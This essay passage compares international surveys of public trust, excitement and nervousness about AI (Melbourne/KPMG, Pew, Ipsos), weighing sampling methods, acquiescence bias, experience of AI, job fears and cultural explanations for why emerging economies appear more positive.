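For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne collaborated on the study with the consulting firm KPMG, which partly funded it, though the university's team says it conducted the research independently. The researchers aimed for representative samples, but had somewhat too few people over 65 in eight countries and too many city dwellers in three. Respondents answered questions about AI in general or about one of three uses: generative AI, healthcare or human resources.

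In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Melbourne Business School reports that the differences between the two groups remain after controlling for age and education, a more direct test than the estimates above. Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia were unusually positive for advanced economies.

The researchers suggest that AI offers people in emerging economies greater relative benefits and opportunities, so they have more reason to embrace it as a way to speed up economic progress. The survey shows that people there use AI more and report more benefits from it, but not that this is why they trust it. The researchers say only that the pattern "may be due to" these benefits and opportunities.

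The Melbourne survey was also online, so it has the same main limitation as Ipsos's. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), does not. Pew surveyed 25 countries, interviewing 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April and 5,023 Americans in June. It interviewed people face to face in all nine emerging markets it covered (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey) and in Israel. It used the telephone in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries, and standing panels of respondents in Australia and the United States.

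Face-to-face interviews reach people who would never join an online panel. In Indonesia, 43% of respondents told Pew that they had heard or read nothing at all about AI. In the same year, 91% of Ipsos's Indonesian respondents said they had a good understanding of it. The two surveys are very unlikely to describe the same population.

Pew's question also differs from Ipsos's, since it asks people to weigh excitement against concern. The table averages the country results within three groups.

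| Pew, 2025 | Countries | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 4 | 11 | 42 | 46 | 1 |
| Other high-income countries | 12 | 18 | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Emerging markets | 9 | 16 | 41 | 32 | 12 |

In Pew's results, the gap between emerging markets and most rich countries disappears. Only the English-speaking countries stand apart, mainly because they are more concerned. Indonesia and France are almost identical. Among Indonesians, 14% are mainly excited, 32% are mainly concerned and 49% feel both equally, compared with 15%, 35% and 49% among the French. In the Ipsos survey of the same year, Indonesians were twice as likely as the French to be excited (80% against 40%).

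The choice of countries doesn't explain this. Seven of the nine emerging markets and ten of the twelve other high-income countries were also in the 2023 Ipsos survey, where excitement averaged 66% in the first group and 48% in the second. In Pew's survey, people in those seven emerging markets were slightly less likely to be mainly excited than people in those ten high-income countries (15% against 17%). However, Pew did not survey China, Thailand or Malaysia, where Ipsos finds some of the highest excitement.

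We can't tell how much of the change comes from Pew's samples and how much from its question, but the samples probably matter. In Pew's results, people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited, and they can be much less likely to be mainly concerned. In Greece, 20% of them are mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. Differences in internet use could therefore bias a sample far more than differences in education, so the 12-point ceiling above may be too low for connected samples as a whole.

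Neither the samples nor age can explain why English-speaking countries are so uneasy about AI. Ipsos's samples in these countries are representative, except in Ireland, and nervousness in its data hardly varies with age, income or education. In Pew's survey, age also makes little difference to how concerned Americans are. Among Americans under 35, 47% are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 35% of Germans aged 50 and over.

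### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. This habit, called acquiescence, could affect Ipsos's figures for excitement, nervousness and trust. In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), Harzing describes major differences in answering styles across 26 countries, including how readily people choose extreme or middle answers.

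Smith, Vignoles and colleagues review the earlier evidence in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* and add data from 33 nations. One study they cite measured acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, by counting how often people agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Across ten countries, people did this more often where national income was lower, a pattern that would exaggerate Ipsos's gap. Another study found that estimates of national acquiescence from separate surveys correlated at 0.5 to 0.7, even though the surveys asked different people different questions. In the authors' own data, acquiescence on agree–disagree scales was strongest in cultures that value harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence.

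A simple check for a habit of agreeing is to add each country's excited and nervous shares. The habit should raise both shares, and therefore their total, but largely cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

| Country, 2026 | Excited plus nervous | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|
| India | 142 | +16 |
| Thailand | 138 | +16 |
| China | 123 | +43 |
| Indonesia | 119 | +33 |
| South Korea | 114 | +34 |
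| Australia | 103 | −31 |
| United States | 97 | −31 |
| Canada | 93 | −41 |
| Britain | 91 | −33 |
| France | 82 | −16 |
| Germany | 78 | −4 |
| Japan | 78 | +16 |

The totals average 131 in the four emerging markets and 91 in the six Western countries. If acquiescence caused all of that 40-point difference and raised both answers equally, it would account for about 20 points of the 46-point gap in excitement between the two groups.

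The other 26 points would remain. More people are excited than nervous in every Asian country in the table, and the reverse is true in every Western country. Japan has the same positive balance as India and Thailand, although its level of excitement is fairly low. A habit of agreeing would not produce this pattern unless it affected one statement much more than the other.

The totals may also overstate acquiescence, because mixed feelings would produce the same result. Someone who finds AI useful at work and worries about fraud can sincerely agree that it makes them both excited and nervous. Pew's question provides a partial check, since it doesn't ask people to agree with anything. If Indians were more ambivalent than Germans, more of them should say they feel both equally, but only 39% do, compared with 53% of Germans. Among those who gave an answer, the two countries are level. That makes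 acquiescence a more likely reason for India's high total, although people in Pew's Indian sample are also much less likely to be online than those in Ipsos's.

Acquiescence might also explain part of the greater trust in other *people* not to discriminate in optimistic countries (81% in India against 38% in the United States in 2026), though those societies may be more trusting. A survey could distinguish these explanations by including reversed statements, such as one that people usually discriminate, but the AI Monitor's trust statements are all worded so that agreeing expresses trust.

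The gap also appears when Ipsos doesn't ask people to agree or disagree. In 2023 it asked whether AI would make various things better, worse or no different over the next three to five years. Among Indonesians, 72% expected it to improve the time they take to get things done and 58% expected better health, compared with 46% and 32% of Americans. Both gaps are 26 points, which is smaller than the 39-point gap on excitement, as one would expect if acquiescence were inflating the agree–disagree results, but still large. The Melbourne survey also found a gap, with about half of people in emerging economies thinking AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones, where another 25% thought them balanced.

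### Experience of AI and fear for jobs

People in optimistic countries may have benefited more from AI. According to Ipsos, 90% of workers in China say AI has saved them time, compared with 49% in the United States. In the Melbourne survey, 80% of people in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones.

Experience with AI is also consistent with attitudes in some countries where income is not. In 2023, 73% of South Koreans and 64% of Singaporeans said that AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, compared with 36% of Japanese and 34% of Americans. Across the 31 countries, the share who said this had a correlation of 0.97 with excitement, higher than that of any measure Ipsos has used to explain the gap.

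As with knowing which products use AI, a correlation this high suggests that the two questions partly measure the same thing. Excited people are also more likely to try AI and to notice what it does for them. Pew's results fit the theory poorly too. South Koreans who have heard a lot about AI are twice as likely to be mainly excited as those who have heard a little (39% against 19%). But people in richer countries have generally heard more about AI (a correlation of 0.81 with GDP per capita) and are no more excited. However, hearing about AI isn't the same as using it, and Pew did not ask whether AI had helped people.

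Fear of losing one's own job is a much weaker explanation, because workers in the optimistic countries are more likely to expect AI to replace them. According to Ipsos, 64% of workers in Thailand think AI will replace their job, compared with 25% in the United States. In 2023, when the question covered the next five years, the figures were similar at 69% and 28%. Australia was the most nervous country that year, yet only 31% of its workers expected AI to replace them. Across all 31 countries, the correlation between expecting to be replaced and nervousness was close to zero.

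Age groups show the same pattern. In 2023, 45% of Gen Z workers expected AI to replace their job, compared with 27% of boomer workers. Yet Gen Z was far more excited about AI than boomers were, and no more nervous.

Many respondents may not understand "replace" to mean unemployment. In Thailand, 66% of workers also expected AI to make their job better, so at least a third of them must have expected both. They may imagine moving to better work, or handing AI the duller parts of their current work.

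Westerners may still worry about other people's jobs. In 2023, only 21% of Americans thought AI would improve the job market, compared with 53% of Thais. But the share was lowest in South Korea, at 17%, and South Koreans were among the most excited and least nervous people in the survey.

### Values and culture

Academic studies of individuals have had limited success in explaining differences between countries. The World Values Survey question that Flanders and Nungsari used, on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, doesn't ask for agreement with a statement. Among people who chose either answer, the share calling AI good varied only modestly between their three groups of countries:

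- In the religious-traditional group (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco), the average was 66%.
- In a group of ten that includes Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Sweden, Thailand and the United States, it was 61%.
- In the remaining ten, which include Colombia, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa, it was 57%.

These groups differ by 9 points at most, and the one containing most of the rich countries is in the middle. The 66% may also be too high, because it leaves out people who had not heard of AI or gave no opinion. The researchers warn that those who answered were an especially selective group in Indonesia and Egypt.

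Flanders and Nungsari also tested whether the factors that predict attitudes in some countries predict them in others. They trained a statistical model on 23 countries at a time and used it to distinguish favourable from unfavourable people in the one left out. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.65. It was below 0.55 in Indonesia, Egypt, Bangladesh and Morocco, so patterns from other countries predicted attitudes poorly there. This counts against explaining the whole gap with one factor that works the same way everywhere, such as education or trust in institutions.

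Some researchers look to culture instead. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reviews several comparisons, including a 48-country study that asked people to imagine having an AI as their boss. People from less developed countries were less negative about the idea, and those from East Asia were mostly trusting, while Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral. The review also cites a study in which Japanese people were less afraid than Swedes of losing their jobs to AI, possibly because Japanese employers are less inclined to put AI ahead of their workers. Ipsos's results don't fit this finding well, since 33% of Japanese workers in 2023 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 17% of Swedes, though workers may expect to be replaced without fearing it.

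Japan gives little support to cultural explanations more generally. *GAAIS-J*, which translated a scale of attitudes to AI into Japanese, notes that researchers often attribute Japan's supposedly unusual acceptance of AI to animism, the belief that objects can have spirits, and to media portrayals of AI, but that later work on robots found more similarity between cultures than researchers had assumed. An explanation based on animism would also have to account for why the Japanese are calm about AI but not especially excited by it.
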